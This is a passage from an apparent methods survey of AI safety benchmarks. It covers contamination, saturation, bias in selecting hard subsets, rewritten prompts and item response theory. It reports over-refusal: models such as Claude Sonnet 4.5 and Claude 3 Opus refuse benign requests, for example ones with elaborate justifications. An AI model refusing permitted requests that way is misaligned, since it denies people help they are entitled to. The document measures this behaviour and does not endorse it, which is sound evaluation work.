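Golchin and Wetter conclude that duplication can inflate safety scores, but it can also lower them. Suppose a test has 100 distinct requests and a model refuses 90 of them. If the author adds 20 near-copies of a request that the model refuses, the score rises to 110/120, or 91.7%. If the 20 copies repeat a request that the model answers, it falls to 90/120, or 75%. If the author picked the request to copy at random, the score would rise nine times in ten and fall one time in ten, for an average of exactly 90%. Duplicates raise a score when the repeated requests are easier than the rest, as they probably are if authors keep reusing the same blunt phrases.

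Duplicates reliably make a result look more certain than it is. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports that 38 of its own 200 harmful queries were redundant, all of them from a single source, which left the equivalent of 162 independent queries. The paper notes that this does not shift the average in expectation, but that an error interval calculated for 200 independent queries is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162) = 1.11. A reported margin of 5 points should be about 5.6.

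### Prompts that models have trained on

A request can also become easy after a benchmark is published, because the benchmark's prompts can end up in training data. Researchers call this contamination. A model may then refuse a test prompt because it has learned to refuse that exact prompt.

Tülu 3's developers searched public training sets for prompts from their own tests. They split each test prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looked for runs of eight tokens that also appeared in a training example. A test prompt counted as overlapping if the runs it shared with a single training example covered more than half of the prompt. The table gives the share of each safety test's prompts that overlapped. A dash means the developers listed no overlap above 5%.

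| Training set | Do-Anything-Now | JailbreakTrigger | HarmBench | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSys Chat (conversations with chatbots) | 90.3% | 75.0% | 9.4% | – |
| WildChat (conversations with GPT-4) | 54.0% | 9.0% | – | – |
| WildGuardMix (safety data) | 39.7% | 19.0% | – | – |
| WildJailbreak (safety data) | – | – | 6.3% | 8.2% |

Do-Anything-Now is a collection of jailbreaks found in real use, so naturally people had typed many of them into chatbots. The developers left LMSys Chat out of their training data and removed the overlapping examples from the other three sets, which shrank each set by between 0.7% and 5.4%. A small part of a training set can therefore overlap with more than half of a test.

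The amount of overlap varies widely between pairs of datasets. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) searched a collection of safety training texts and found 2 of AdvBench's 520 prompts, but 196 of 1,000 prompts from another test, BeaverTails. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that 21.3% of the test prompts in Aegis-2.0 overlapped with a safety classifier's training data. Researchers sometimes reuse test prompts deliberately. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026), they trained models on 250 AdvBench requests and checked those requests against HarmBench before testing the models on it. They found no duplicate prompts but some related intents, so they do not claim that the two sets are fully independent.

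Searches for shared wording also miss paraphrases. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) tested filters from recent model releases, and some standard ones, on training examples that restate a test problem in other words. Together, the filters caught 10.87% of these examples for one set of coding problems and 0.57% for another. Filters may do no better on harmful requests, which are short and easy to rephrase, but this is a guess based on coding tests.

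There is much less evidence on how far contamination raises safety scores. Xie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they did not know whether contamination would become as serious for safety benchmarks as for tests of ability, and suggested a private version of *SORRY-Bench* as a remedy. Researchers have measured the effect directly for tests of ability. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model trained on three copies of six reasoning benchmarks and 10,000 clean examples scored 10.8 points higher on average than the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples.

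*Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes reward models, which grade other models' replies during training. The developers found that their training data shared prompts with RewardBench, the test they were using. After they removed those prompts and retrained two models, both models' safety scores rose. This puzzled the developers, since real contamination should have inflated the earlier scores.

Contamination can be expected to have mixed effects in chat models. A leaked mathematics problem usually comes with its correct answer, but a leaked jailbreak in a chat log may come with the harmful reply, and a model that learns from this pair should become less safe. Tülu 3's developers also trained a version without WildChat, and its average safety score was 95.2, compared with 93.1 for the version that included it. They had already removed the overlapping prompts, so the difference doesn't measure contamination,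 but it suggests that ordinary chat logs are not a good source of refusals.

Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on any of its prompts. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 ran six safety tests, including HarmBench and XSTest, during training runs. Anyone who repeatedly picks the training recipe that does best on a test will get a somewhat higher score than the model would earn on new prompts of the same kind. *Olmo 3* (2025) therefore reports four further safety tests separately as "unseen". MLCommons is stricter with *AILuminate*. It keeps the official prompts confidential, publishes a tenth of a separate practice set, and holds back reserve prompts that it can rotate in to check for overfitting.

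### When nearly every model passes

A benchmark is saturated when nearly all the tested models score near the maximum, so it hardly distinguishes between them. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* examined four sets of harmful requests in version 1.17.0 of HELM Safety, which covers 81 models, and found three of the sets saturated. AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest had mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. HarmBench's mean pass rate was 0.67.

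These figures use the audit's strict pass rule, so the high pass rates are more likely to come from the content of the tests than from a lenient cut-off. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page, which republishes the HELM results, also marks the benchmark as saturated.

HarmBench's items are more varied. Of the 398 in the audit, 199 are direct requests, 99 place the request in a longer scenario and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Scores on the copyright items depend partly on what a model has memorised, so the lower pass rate doesn't only reflect harm that is hard to recognise. The closed models averaged 0.776 and the open ones 0.507. A gap that large could hardly appear on a test where the average model passes 93% of items.

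Whether a test is saturated depends on which models take it. According to the audit, the three saturated sets might still measure weaker models well. Researchers who compare models still often drop such tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 benchmarks, left out the saturated versions of four of them and kept the harder versions. One of the omitted versions was the part of MoralChoice, a test of moral decisions, in which the right choice is fairly clear.

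Dropping a saturated test does little harm to a ranking of models, but the test may still have some value. *SSP-Bench* compared scores on older, fixed refusal tests with scores on its newly generated prompts. The correlation was only 0.31 for the fixed test labelled "Anthropic Red Team", but it was 0.61 for "Simple Safety" and 0.73 for the average of the fixed refusal tests. Scores on some of the old tests evidently still help predict how models will handle new requests.

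### An easy test and an inflated score

An easy test doesn't always inflate a score. A score is inflated only if someone uses it to support a claim for which the true figure is lower. Model A's 94.1% is accurate for the harmful requests in the invented test, but whether it is too high depends on what the reader wants to know.

| What a reader wants to know about model A | Its actual rate | Error if the reader uses 94.1% |
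|---|---|---|
| How often it refuses plain harmful requests | 99% | 4.9 points too low |
| How often it refuses disguised harmful requests | 60% | 34.1 points too high |
| How often it would refuse on a service where half of the harmful requests are disguised | 79.5% | 14.6 points too high |

A reader who knows the success rate in each stratum can correct all three errors by reweighting those rates. Contamination is harder to correct because it changes the rates themselves, and it can inflate the score even on a difficult test. If A had trained on the 100 disguised requests and refused 95 of them, but still refused only 60 of 100 new ones, no weighting of the old results would recover the 60% rate.

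The remedy is to write new items of the same kind and compare the scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, describes how the company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, writing new problems that matched the old ones in style and difficulty. Some of the leading models did about equally well on both sets, while certain Phi and Mistral models did clearly worse on the new one. The gap varied so much between models that no single correction would have worked for all.

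### Reasons to keep easy requests

A test that every current model passes can still detect when the next version gets worse. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used the same two tests on Olmo 3 at each stage of its training. In the version meant for ordinary chat, the share of unsafe replies on AILuminate fell from 35.4% in the base model to 4.8% after training on example replies. It then rose during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, and the finished model ended at 9.8%. On SORRY-Bench, the same model's share fell from 39.0% to 3.0% and ended at 3.9%. Comparing only the base and finished models would have shown a large improvement but missed the partial reversal.

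AdvBench can detect such changes even though its prompts are blunt and many are near-duplicates. *Similar Models Learn Differently* compared models that had read either ordinary web text or safety texts near the end of their first phase of training. After preference training, refusal on AdvBench fell by 11.8 points in the models that had read web text and by 7.2 points in those that had read safety texts. Only two AdvBench prompts appeared in the safety texts, so memorised prompts can't account for the difference.

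Easy requests can also test whether a model meets a minimum standard. MLCommons describes AILuminate's physical and non-physical hazards as a baseline of safety for all models everywhere, and expects some developers to be stricter. A high average is unremarkable on a test of minimum safety, so the failures matter more. Model A's seven harmful replies to plain requests barely affect its score, but in each case the request was openly harmful. A developer would want to read all seven before releasing the model.

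Blunt requests may also resemble real misuse more closely than their critics think. Golchin and Wetter argue that even minimally skilled attackers rarely use such self-incriminating language, which is plausible for people who expect a refusal and plan around it. But AILuminate's "naive" users include vulnerable people as well as malicious ones, and someone thinking about self-harm has no obvious reason to disguise the question.

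The frequency of phrases in AdvBench shows how researchers word harmful requests, not how users do. The chat logs that Tülu 3's developers searched are only slightly more informative. They show that people do send elaborate jailbreaks, but some of the HarmBench prompts in LMSys Chat may come from people who pasted in the benchmark to see what would happen. An overlap count also doesn't measure what share of harmful requests are disguised. Each ten-percentage-point rise in that share lowers model A's overall refusal rate by 3.9 points and model B's by 1.3.

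## How hard subsets are chosen, and for whom they are hard

Authors can keep easy requests from dominating a benchmark by also reporting results on a hard subset, made up of items that they expect models to fail or have seen models fail. They can write these items from scratch, rewrite easier prompts, or run several models on a large pool of prompts and keep the ones those models fail. An item that one model fails may be easy for another, so how authors pick hard items can determine which model scores best.

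### Questions written to look harmful

*XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. Some contain a word that also has a harmful meaning, as in where to buy a can of coke. Others describe acts that are harmless because of their target or setting, such as killing weeds or stealing a car in a video game. *XSTEST* also includes 200 harmful counterparts, made by changing the questions as little as possible, for example from "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". A rule that refuses every message containing "kill" would be right to refuse the person question but wrong to refuse the Python one.

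The questions were chosen for their wording, not for how any model answered them, so models would not necessarily fail them. The researchers graded the replies of several 2023 models by hand. The table shows how often two of those models refused outright. Llama 2 had its original system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation.

| Harmless questions | Example | Llama 2 | GPT-4 |
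|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in a harmless setting | Building a weapon in Minecraft | 96% | 0% |
| Definitions | What LSD is | 40% | 4% |
| Private details of fictional characters | James Bond's social security number | 44% | 52% |
| All 250 questions | | 38% | 6.4% |

GPT-4 refused 16 questions outright, 13 of which asked for private details of fictional characters. Llama 2 refused 24 of the 25 questions about violence in a harmless setting, and GPT-4 refused none of those outright. A subset made of Llama 2's failures would therefore overstate GPT-4's performance, and GPT-4 would rank last on a subset made of its own failures.

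Difficulty also depends on how researchers set up the model. Llama 2 refused 38% of the questions with its system prompt and 14% without it. Mistral 7B's refusal rate rose from 0.8% to 9.6% when Röttger and colleagues gave it a system prompt about safety.

Hand-written questions can also stop being hard. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) considered XSTest too simple for the newest models because Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of its 250 questions properly.

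### Prompts kept because models refused them

Cui and colleagues generated a much larger set automatically. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests in ten categories and rewrote each into five versions meant to sound risky but be harmless. Three other models voted on whether each version was safe, and about 80,000 passed. Recent models refused few of these prompts, so the team also made a harder subset, OR-Bench-Hard-1K, by randomly drawing about 1,000 prompts from those that at least three large, recent models had refused. They give six examples of the models used as filters: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen1.5 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

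| Model | Named in the filter | Refused, all 80,000 prompts | Refused, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | yes | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | yes | 13.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | yes | 5.1% | 46.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | yes | 2.2% | 37.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 version | yes | 0.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 version | no | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | no | 16.5% | 87.4% |
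| Mistral Large | no | 1.4% | 9.7% |

If only those six models were used to filter the prompts, the selection rule partly explains their high average refusal rate. Each prompt in the subset was refused by at least three of the six, so their average on the filtering run must be at least 50%. Their reported average is 62%, including 88.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The filter also changed the models' ranking. On all 80,000 prompts, Claude 3 Opus refused about a quarter as often as the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on the hard subset it refused far more often. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the 70B model refused least on the full set and most on the hard subset. Cui and colleagues suggest that how they built the subset may explain the Llama 2 result. They are probably right, since the 70B model is the only one of the three that they name in the filter.

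The change in judging method probably doesn't explain the difference in scores between the full set and the hard subset. The team identified refusals by searching for refusal phrases on the full set and by using GPT-4 as the judge on the hard subset. When they applied both methods to samples of the same replies, the results differed by at most 5.5 percentage points.

A hard subset can still be disproportionately hard for a model left out of the filter if the filter included a closely related model. Llama 3 8B refused 6.8% of the full set and 69.3% of the hard subset, although the filter included only the larger version of Llama 3, not the 8B model. Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate rose from 20.9% to 96.2%. Models from one family probably share much of their training, and therefore many of their mistakes.

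This bias makes it harder to measure progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 43.8% of the hard subset and Llama 3.1 70B only 3.0%, far less than the older Claude and Llama models used to select the prompts. Some of the drop is probably real. Cui and colleagues note that Anthropic also found less over-refusal in Claude 3.5 in its own tests, and that Llama 3.1 70B answered 30.0% of a separate set of harmful prompts, up from 21.3% for Llama 3 70B, so it had become more likely to answer in general. But because only the older models helped select the prompts, the comparison exaggerates the improvement by an unknown amount.

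### Failures that disappear on a rerun

A model's reply to the same prompt can vary between runs, so some of the failures a filter catches are due to chance. Suppose model C answers 1,000 harmless prompts. It always refuses 40 of them and has a 5% chance of refusing each of the other 960. On one run it refuses about 40 + 48 = 88 prompts, or 8.8%.

A researcher keeps those 88 prompts as a hard subset, on which C's refusal rate is 100% because C refused all of them. When C answers the 88 again, it refuses the same 40 but only about 2.4 of the 48 it had refused by chance. Its refusal rate falls to 42.4 / 88 = 48%, even though the model has not changed.

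Model D also always refuses 40 prompts and has a 5% chance of refusing each of the others, but its 40 are different from C's. About two of D's 40 are in the subset. D refuses those two and about 5% of the other 86, which comes to 6.3 prompts, or 7% of the subset.

| Prompts, each scored on a new run | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| The 88 that C refused once | 48% | 7% |
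| The 42 that C refused twice in a row | 95% | 5% |

The last row uses a stricter filter, which keeps a prompt only if C refuses it on two runs. This removes nearly all of the chance failures, but it makes the comparison with D even more lopsided, because the subset now consists almost entirely of C's particular weaknesses. To compare C and D fairly, the researcher would have to choose the prompts with other models, preferably unrelated ones, or fit a statistical model that estimates each item's difficulty from many models' answers.

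The number of failures that a filter requires strongly affects how many tasks it flags as hard. Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) built *DEONTICBENCH*, a set of 6,232 tasks in which a model has to apply written rules, such as tax law or an airline's baggage policy. To find hard tasks, they ran o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice each and flagged every task that at least one of the six runs got wrong. Suppose all three models can do a task but fail 5% of the time, independently on each run. The chance that at least one run fails is 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26.5%, so the filter would flag about a quarter of such tasks as potentially hard. If it required at least three of the six runs to fail, as in a six-model version of the OR-Bench rule, it would flag 0.2% of them.

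People then reviewed the flagged tasks, removed noisy or ambiguous ones and kept those they considered challenging. This helps guard against bad tasks, but a reviewer can't tell from reading a difficult task whether the model failed because of the difficulty or by chance. The easiest way to find out is to run the model again.

On the hard tasks, GPT-5.1 outscored the newer GPT-5.2 in 11 of 12 comparisons across four of the five task sets and three ways of prompting. Dou and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger general reasoning doesn't directly carry over to their benchmark. However, GPT-5.2 helped select the tasks and GPT-5.1 did not, and C and D show that this alone can give two equally good models different scores.

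The filter can't be the whole explanation, because o3 was also part of it and still had the highest score of any model on both the tax calculations and the baggage fees. The subsets are also small, with 28 to 80 tasks each, and the error margins are wide. Scores for both GPT models on the unfiltered tasks would help settle the question.

### Wrong labels collect in the subset

Models also fail items whose official answer is wrong, so a filter based on failures collects labelling mistakes along with hard items. A score well below chance may be a sign of such mistakes. When eight models answered the hard yes-or-no questions about housing law directly, they scored between 17.4 and 32.1 on F1 averaged over the "yes" and "no" answers. Random guessing would score about 50 if the two answers were equally common, and somewhat less otherwise.

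Only three of the eight models were used in the filter. Models from different developers may have misread the same laws in the same way, or the review may have missed some wrong official answers. Dou and colleagues also count unusable replies as errors, which lowers the scores somewhat.

A small share of wrong labels in a large pool can become a large share in a hard subset. Cui and colleagues found that their three-model vote accepted 96% of harmless prompts but also 16% of harmful ones. If 10% of the prompts were harmful before the vote, 864 harmless and 16 harmful prompts out of every 1,000 would pass. Harmful prompts would make up 16 / 880 = 1.8% of the benchmark, or about 1,440 of its 80,000 prompts.

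The refusal filter then selects from this mixture. Suppose, for illustration, that three or more models refuse 2% of the harmless prompts and 50% of the mislabelled harmful ones. The filter would keep about 1,570 harmless prompts and 720 mislabelled ones, raising the share of wrong labels from 1.8% to 31%. The benchmark would count each correct refusal of those 720 prompts as an over-refusal.

Cui and colleagues warn that their hard subset might include toxic or debatable prompts. In their published examples, a question about dubious tactics for boosting academic performance counts as harmless and one about discreet ways to have sex in public counts as harmful, though a sensible person could disagree with either label.

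The team tried Claude 3 Opus as a fourth judge of whether prompts were safe, but dropped it because it labelled many prompts toxic that the others considered safe. It agreed with Llama 3 70B only 56% of the time and with Gemini 1.5 Pro only 53%. Its 91.0% refusal rate on the hard subset therefore partly reflects a stricter threshold for harm than that of the three models whose votes set the labels. A stricter threshold may still be a fault in a product, but it is a different fault from failing to identify harmless questions.

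Wrong labels may also have strengthened one of the paper's main findings. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). Cui and colleagues conclude that most models face a trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Much of that trade-off is probably real, but any harmful prompts mislabeled as harmless would raise the correlation, because models that are good at refusing harmful prompts would refuse those too.

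### Anthropic's rewritten prompts

Rewriting easy prompts avoids the rerun effect, because prompts are not selected by whether a model failed them. Anthropic's standard single-turn tests were nearly saturated, so the company created experimental versions meant to be more difficult. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 compares a standard test with a rewritten one.

The standard test uses about 6,000 handwritten prompts on 15 topics, in seven languages. The harder version has 140,000 synthetic prompts, all in English, with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign prompts for each of 14 topics. Anthropic rewrote the harmful prompts to make their intent less explicit and the benign ones to add elaborate justifications and academic framing. For example, a plain question about how unconscious bias forms became a question from a psychology student writing a thesis.

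The change had a large effect on over-refusal. The table gives the percentage of benign prompts that each model refused. The English column comes from the card's breakdown of the standard test by language.

| Benign prompts refused | Standard, all languages | Standard, English only | Harder, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.83% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
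| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.26% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest refusal rate on the standard test and the highest on the harder one. Opus 4.6 refused over seven times as often as Sonnet 4.5 on the standard prompts, but Sonnet 4.5 refused about 200 times as often as Opus 4.6 on the harder prompts. The reversal is just as clear in the English results alone, so language can't explain it.

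Anthropic attributes the difference to how the models treat long justifications. In the card's main example, a user claims to be a medical student, describes a clinical rotation, a supervisor and a forthcoming presentation, and then asks which symptoms suggest chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 took the detailed story as a possible attempt to appear legitimate and declined. Opus 4.6 concentrated on the question and answered it. Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 11.69% in its default mode to 5.32% with extended thinking, which lets it reason for longer before replying.

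So the rewriting made prompts harder for models that treat elaborate explanations as suspicious. The same explanations may make a question easier for a model that accepts them, because they give an innocent reason for asking it.

That may be part of why Opus 4.6 did better on the "harder" prompts than on the standard ones. Anthropic gives two other reasons. The harder test was only in English, and it left out high-yield explosives, a topic Opus 4.6 treated more cautiously than others. The results by language support the first reason. Restricting the standard test to English lowers Opus 4.6's refusal rate from 0.68% to 0.37%, about half of the drop to 0.04% on the harder test.

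Explosives could account for the rest. If the 15 topics in the standard test are equally large, and Opus 4.6 refuses 5% of the English prompts on explosives and 0.04% of those on the other 14 topics, its average refusal rate would be (14 × 0.04% + 5%) / 15 = 0.37%. The card gives no rate for explosives, so this shows only that the explanation is possible.

The results on harmful requests were much less dramatic.

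| Harmless replies to harmful requests | Standard, all languages | Standard, English only | Harder, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.64% | 99.11% | 99.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.69% | 99.48% | 99.28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.95% | 98.60% | 98.40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.70% | 99.00% | 98.62% |

Sonnet 4.5 appears to have done better on the harder test, scoring 98.40% compared with 97.95%. This time the difference in languages does explain the higher score. Sonnet was weaker in Korean (97.09%) and Mandarin (97.34%) than in English, and its English score fell from 98.60% to 98.40% on the harder prompts. The overall change also differed by mode, with a rise of about a point in default mode and a fall of 0.18 points with extended thinking.

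In English, the harder harmful prompts lowered the scores of three models by 0.2 to 0.4 points and barely changed Opus 4.6's score. Anthropic concludes that its models still perform strongly when users make their intent less explicit. But the rewriting may not have made the requests much harder. Models gave harmful help for most of the requests that Golchin and Wetter rewrote in a similar way. Their models, prompts and judges were different, though, so Anthropic's models may be better at handling such requests. Running one set of rewritten prompts on both groups of models would show how much of the gap comes from the rewriting.

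The benign and harmful prompts in the harder test are also less closely matched than the pairs in XSTest. The benign prompts gained elaborate justifications, while the harmful ones became vaguer. A low refusal rate on the benign prompts therefore doesn't show that Opus 4.6 can tell a sincere justification from a false one.

Elsewhere, the card gives some relevant evidence from a qualitative review of about 700 exchanges on ambiguous requests. Opus 4.6 tended to take technical questions at face value. When asked about machining a firearm-related component, for instance, it gave general advice on milling aluminium. But it refused a question that Opus 4.5 had answered, about which groups would suffer most from a nerve agent in a public place.

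An English-only hard set also cannot show differences between languages, which may be clearest on hard prompts. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) translated 100 English prompts from each of XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard into five other languages. They tested four open models alongside copies with the refusal behaviour disabled, to isolate the refusals caused by safety training. On OR-Bench-Hard, the number of these refusals differed noticeably between English and the other languages. On the two easier sets, the differences were close to zero in most cases.

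### Whether later Anthropic models repeat the pattern

The system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, again reported a better result on the harder harmful requests. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of the card's appendix, Mythos Preview gave harmless replies to 97.84% of the standard requests and 99.14% of the harder ones. Only the standard test covered a new topic, illegal and controlled substances, on which the model failed more than 25% of the time.

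A single topic can produce a gap of that size. If Mythos Preview failed on 25% of prompts about illegal substances and 0.86% of all others, its failure rate on the harder test, its overall score would fall to 97.84% if only about one in nineteen standard prompts were about illegal substances. The change of topics also lowered the score of an older model, Opus 4.6, from 99.64% on the standard test in its own card to 99.27% in the comparison with Mythos Preview, which came after three changes to the test's categories.

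The reversal in over-refusal is harder to follow up. Mythos Preview refused 0.06% of the standard benign prompts, but *Section 8* gives no rate for the harder ones. The short model summaries on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026) don't help either. For Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, the company reports a refusal rate of 0.33% on legitimate requests about elections, but doesn't compare standard and harder prompts. The reversal between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is therefore well documented for one group of models and one style of rewriting, but may not generalise to others.

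### Comparison under stress

A hard subset can reveal a difference between models that a saturated test hides. On the standard test, all four Claude models refused fewer than 1% of benign prompts. The harder test showed that Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse benign prompts that contained long explanations, which is a specific behaviour a developer can try to correct. Such a comparison is fair if neither the models being compared nor their close relatives were used to choose the prompts, and if the labels are sound.

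A model's failure rate on a hard subset is a poor estimate of how often it fails in use. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of OR-Bench-Hard and 9.0% of the full set it came from, and even the full set contains only prompts written to provoke refusals. Cui and colleagues describe the hard-subset results as amplified and consider the full set closer to normal use. They note that randomly chosen everyday prompts produce very few refusals. The same caution is sensible for any deliberately difficult test, including OpenAI's Production Benchmarks.

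To turn a hard-subset score into a rate for actual use, one needs to know what share of requests resemble the subset. Suppose a service receives only benign requests on sensitive topics. A share h of them come with the kind of elaborate justification found in Anthropic's harder test, and the rest resemble its standard English prompts. The expected refusal rates are then

Sonnet 4.5: 8.50% × h + 0.04% × (1 − h)

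Opus 4.6: 0.04% × h + 0.37% × (1 − h)

| Share of requests with elaborate justifications | Sonnet 4.5 refuses | Opus 4.6 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.37% |
| 3.8% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| 10% | 0.89% | 0.34% |

Sonnet 4.5 refuses fewer requests as long as the share stays below about 3.8%, despite its far worse score on the harder test. The share would probably be lower than that in a search box that people use for short factual questions, but it could easily be higher in a chatbot for medical students, who may well explain their coursework before asking a question.

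## Estimating difficulty from models' answers

Anthropic's pair of tests has only two levels of difficulty, and a filter like OR-Bench's depends on which few models it uses. Item response theory instead estimates a difficulty for every item from the answers of many test takers. It comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare candidates who sat different versions of an exam. Researchers who apply it to safety benchmarks treat each language model as a candidate and each safe reply as a correct answer.

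### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Livingston (2020), in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, describes versions of the theory that give each item one, two or three parameters. With two, the probability that a model passes an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

θ (theta) is the model's ability, which on a safety benchmark means its tendency to reply safely. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale, and a model whose ability equals b passes the item half the time. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the probability of passing rises around that point. σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

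Take an easy item and a harder one, both with a = 1.

| Item | P at θ = 0 | P at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, b = −3 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Harder, b = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Both models nearly always pass the easy item, so it hardly separates them. The harder item separates them, and would do so better if its discrimination were higher. With a = 2, the models' probabilities of passing it would be 0.27 and 0.73.

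The formula assumes that performance on every item depends on the same single ability, so the model with more of that ability must be more likely to pass each item. It therefore can't describe models A and B from the invented test, where A does better on plain harmful requests and B does better on disguised ones.

### Fitting the numbers

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 (pass) or 0 (failure) in each cell. A computer then searches for the values of θ, a and b that make this table most probable. It calculates the table's probability by multiplying together P for every pass and 1 − P for every failure. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) explains why this works: if a high-ability system fails an item, the item must be difficult, and vice versa. An item gets a high discrimination if the models that pass it are mostly those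 that do well on the rest of the test.

Suppose the two items above are already fitted, and a new model passes the easy one and fails the harder one. If the model's ability θ were 0, the probability of that pattern would be 0.95 × 0.62 = 0.59. At θ = −1.25, halfway between the two difficulties, the probability would be 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.73. This is the highest value possible, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the model's ability is −1.25.

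Two answers provide little evidence of a model's ability, so researchers often add a prior, an assumption about which abilities are likely before they see any answers. They commonly use a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This prior moves the new model's estimated ability from −1.25 to −0.26. The prior matters less as the number of answers grows, unless nearly all of them are passes.

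The scale has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty does not change any of the probabilities, because only the difference θ − b enters the formula. For the same reason, a model that took only hard items can be compared with one that took only easy items, provided other models link the two sets by taking items from both.

Item response theory's main advantage over a plain average is that it can handle missing answers. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* reports that when every system had answered every item, simple averaging achieved a correlation above 0.95, however much the items differed in difficulty. Averaging failed badly when systems had missed items and which ones they missed depended on difficulty. Item response theory stayed above 0.95 even with only 30% of the answers. Most safety benchmarks give every model every item, so the theory is mainly useful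 there for shortening tests.

### How much one answer tells

Fisher information measures how much an item can tell about a model's ability. In the two-parameter model it is

I = a²P(1 − P)

For a model with θ = 0, the easy item gives 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.045 when calculated from unrounded probabilities, and the harder one gives 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.235, about five times as much information. For a much weaker model with θ = −3, the easy item gives 0.25 and the harder one only 0.028, so an item is informative only for models whose ability is close to its difficulty.

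Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. For a model at θ = 0, the standard error would be 0.47 with a hundred items like the easy one and 0.21 with a hundred like the harder one. Reaching 0.21 with only easy items would take about 520 of them.

Adaptive testing uses this to choose items during the test. It starts from an estimate of 0, gives the model the most informative item, updates the estimate from the reply and repeats until the budget runs out. If the first item has b = 0.5 and a = 1, the estimate under the standard prior rises to 0.5 after a pass and falls to −0.31 after a failure. The next item will probably be close in difficulty to the new estimate, unless an item further away discriminates much better.

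### Short tests that reproduce long ones

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried this on six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They took results for four from HELM Safety and ran the other two, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio, themselves. For each benchmark, they repeatedly set aside ten models at random, fitted the item parameters on the rest and gave the ten a short test. They then compared the ten models' ranking by estimated ability with their ranking by full-benchmark score. "Agreement" is the rank correlation between the two.

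The table shows how many adaptively chosen items it took to reach an agreement of 0.90, and the agreement reached with the same number of randomly chosen items.

| Benchmark | Models | All items | Adaptive items needed | Agreement, adaptive | Agreement, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
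| WMDP-Bio | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On AIR-Bench, a set of adversarial prompts covering 314 categories of risk, the adaptive method needed only six items, a reduction of 99.9%. But random selection did slightly better on HarmBench, and on SafetyBench it reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive method had not reached that level with 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that HarmBench is easy to shorten because models vary little on it. This is hard to accept because little variation should make a ranking harder to recover, and the audit of HELM Safety found closed and open models far apart on HarmBench. A wide spread in scores better explains why almost any sample of items works.

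An agreement of 0.90 also leaves room for many ranking errors. If a short test swapped first place with second, third with fourth and so on through all ten models, the agreement would still be 0.94. A six-item test can separate strong models from weak ones, but a developer choosing between two neighbours in the ranking should run the full benchmark.

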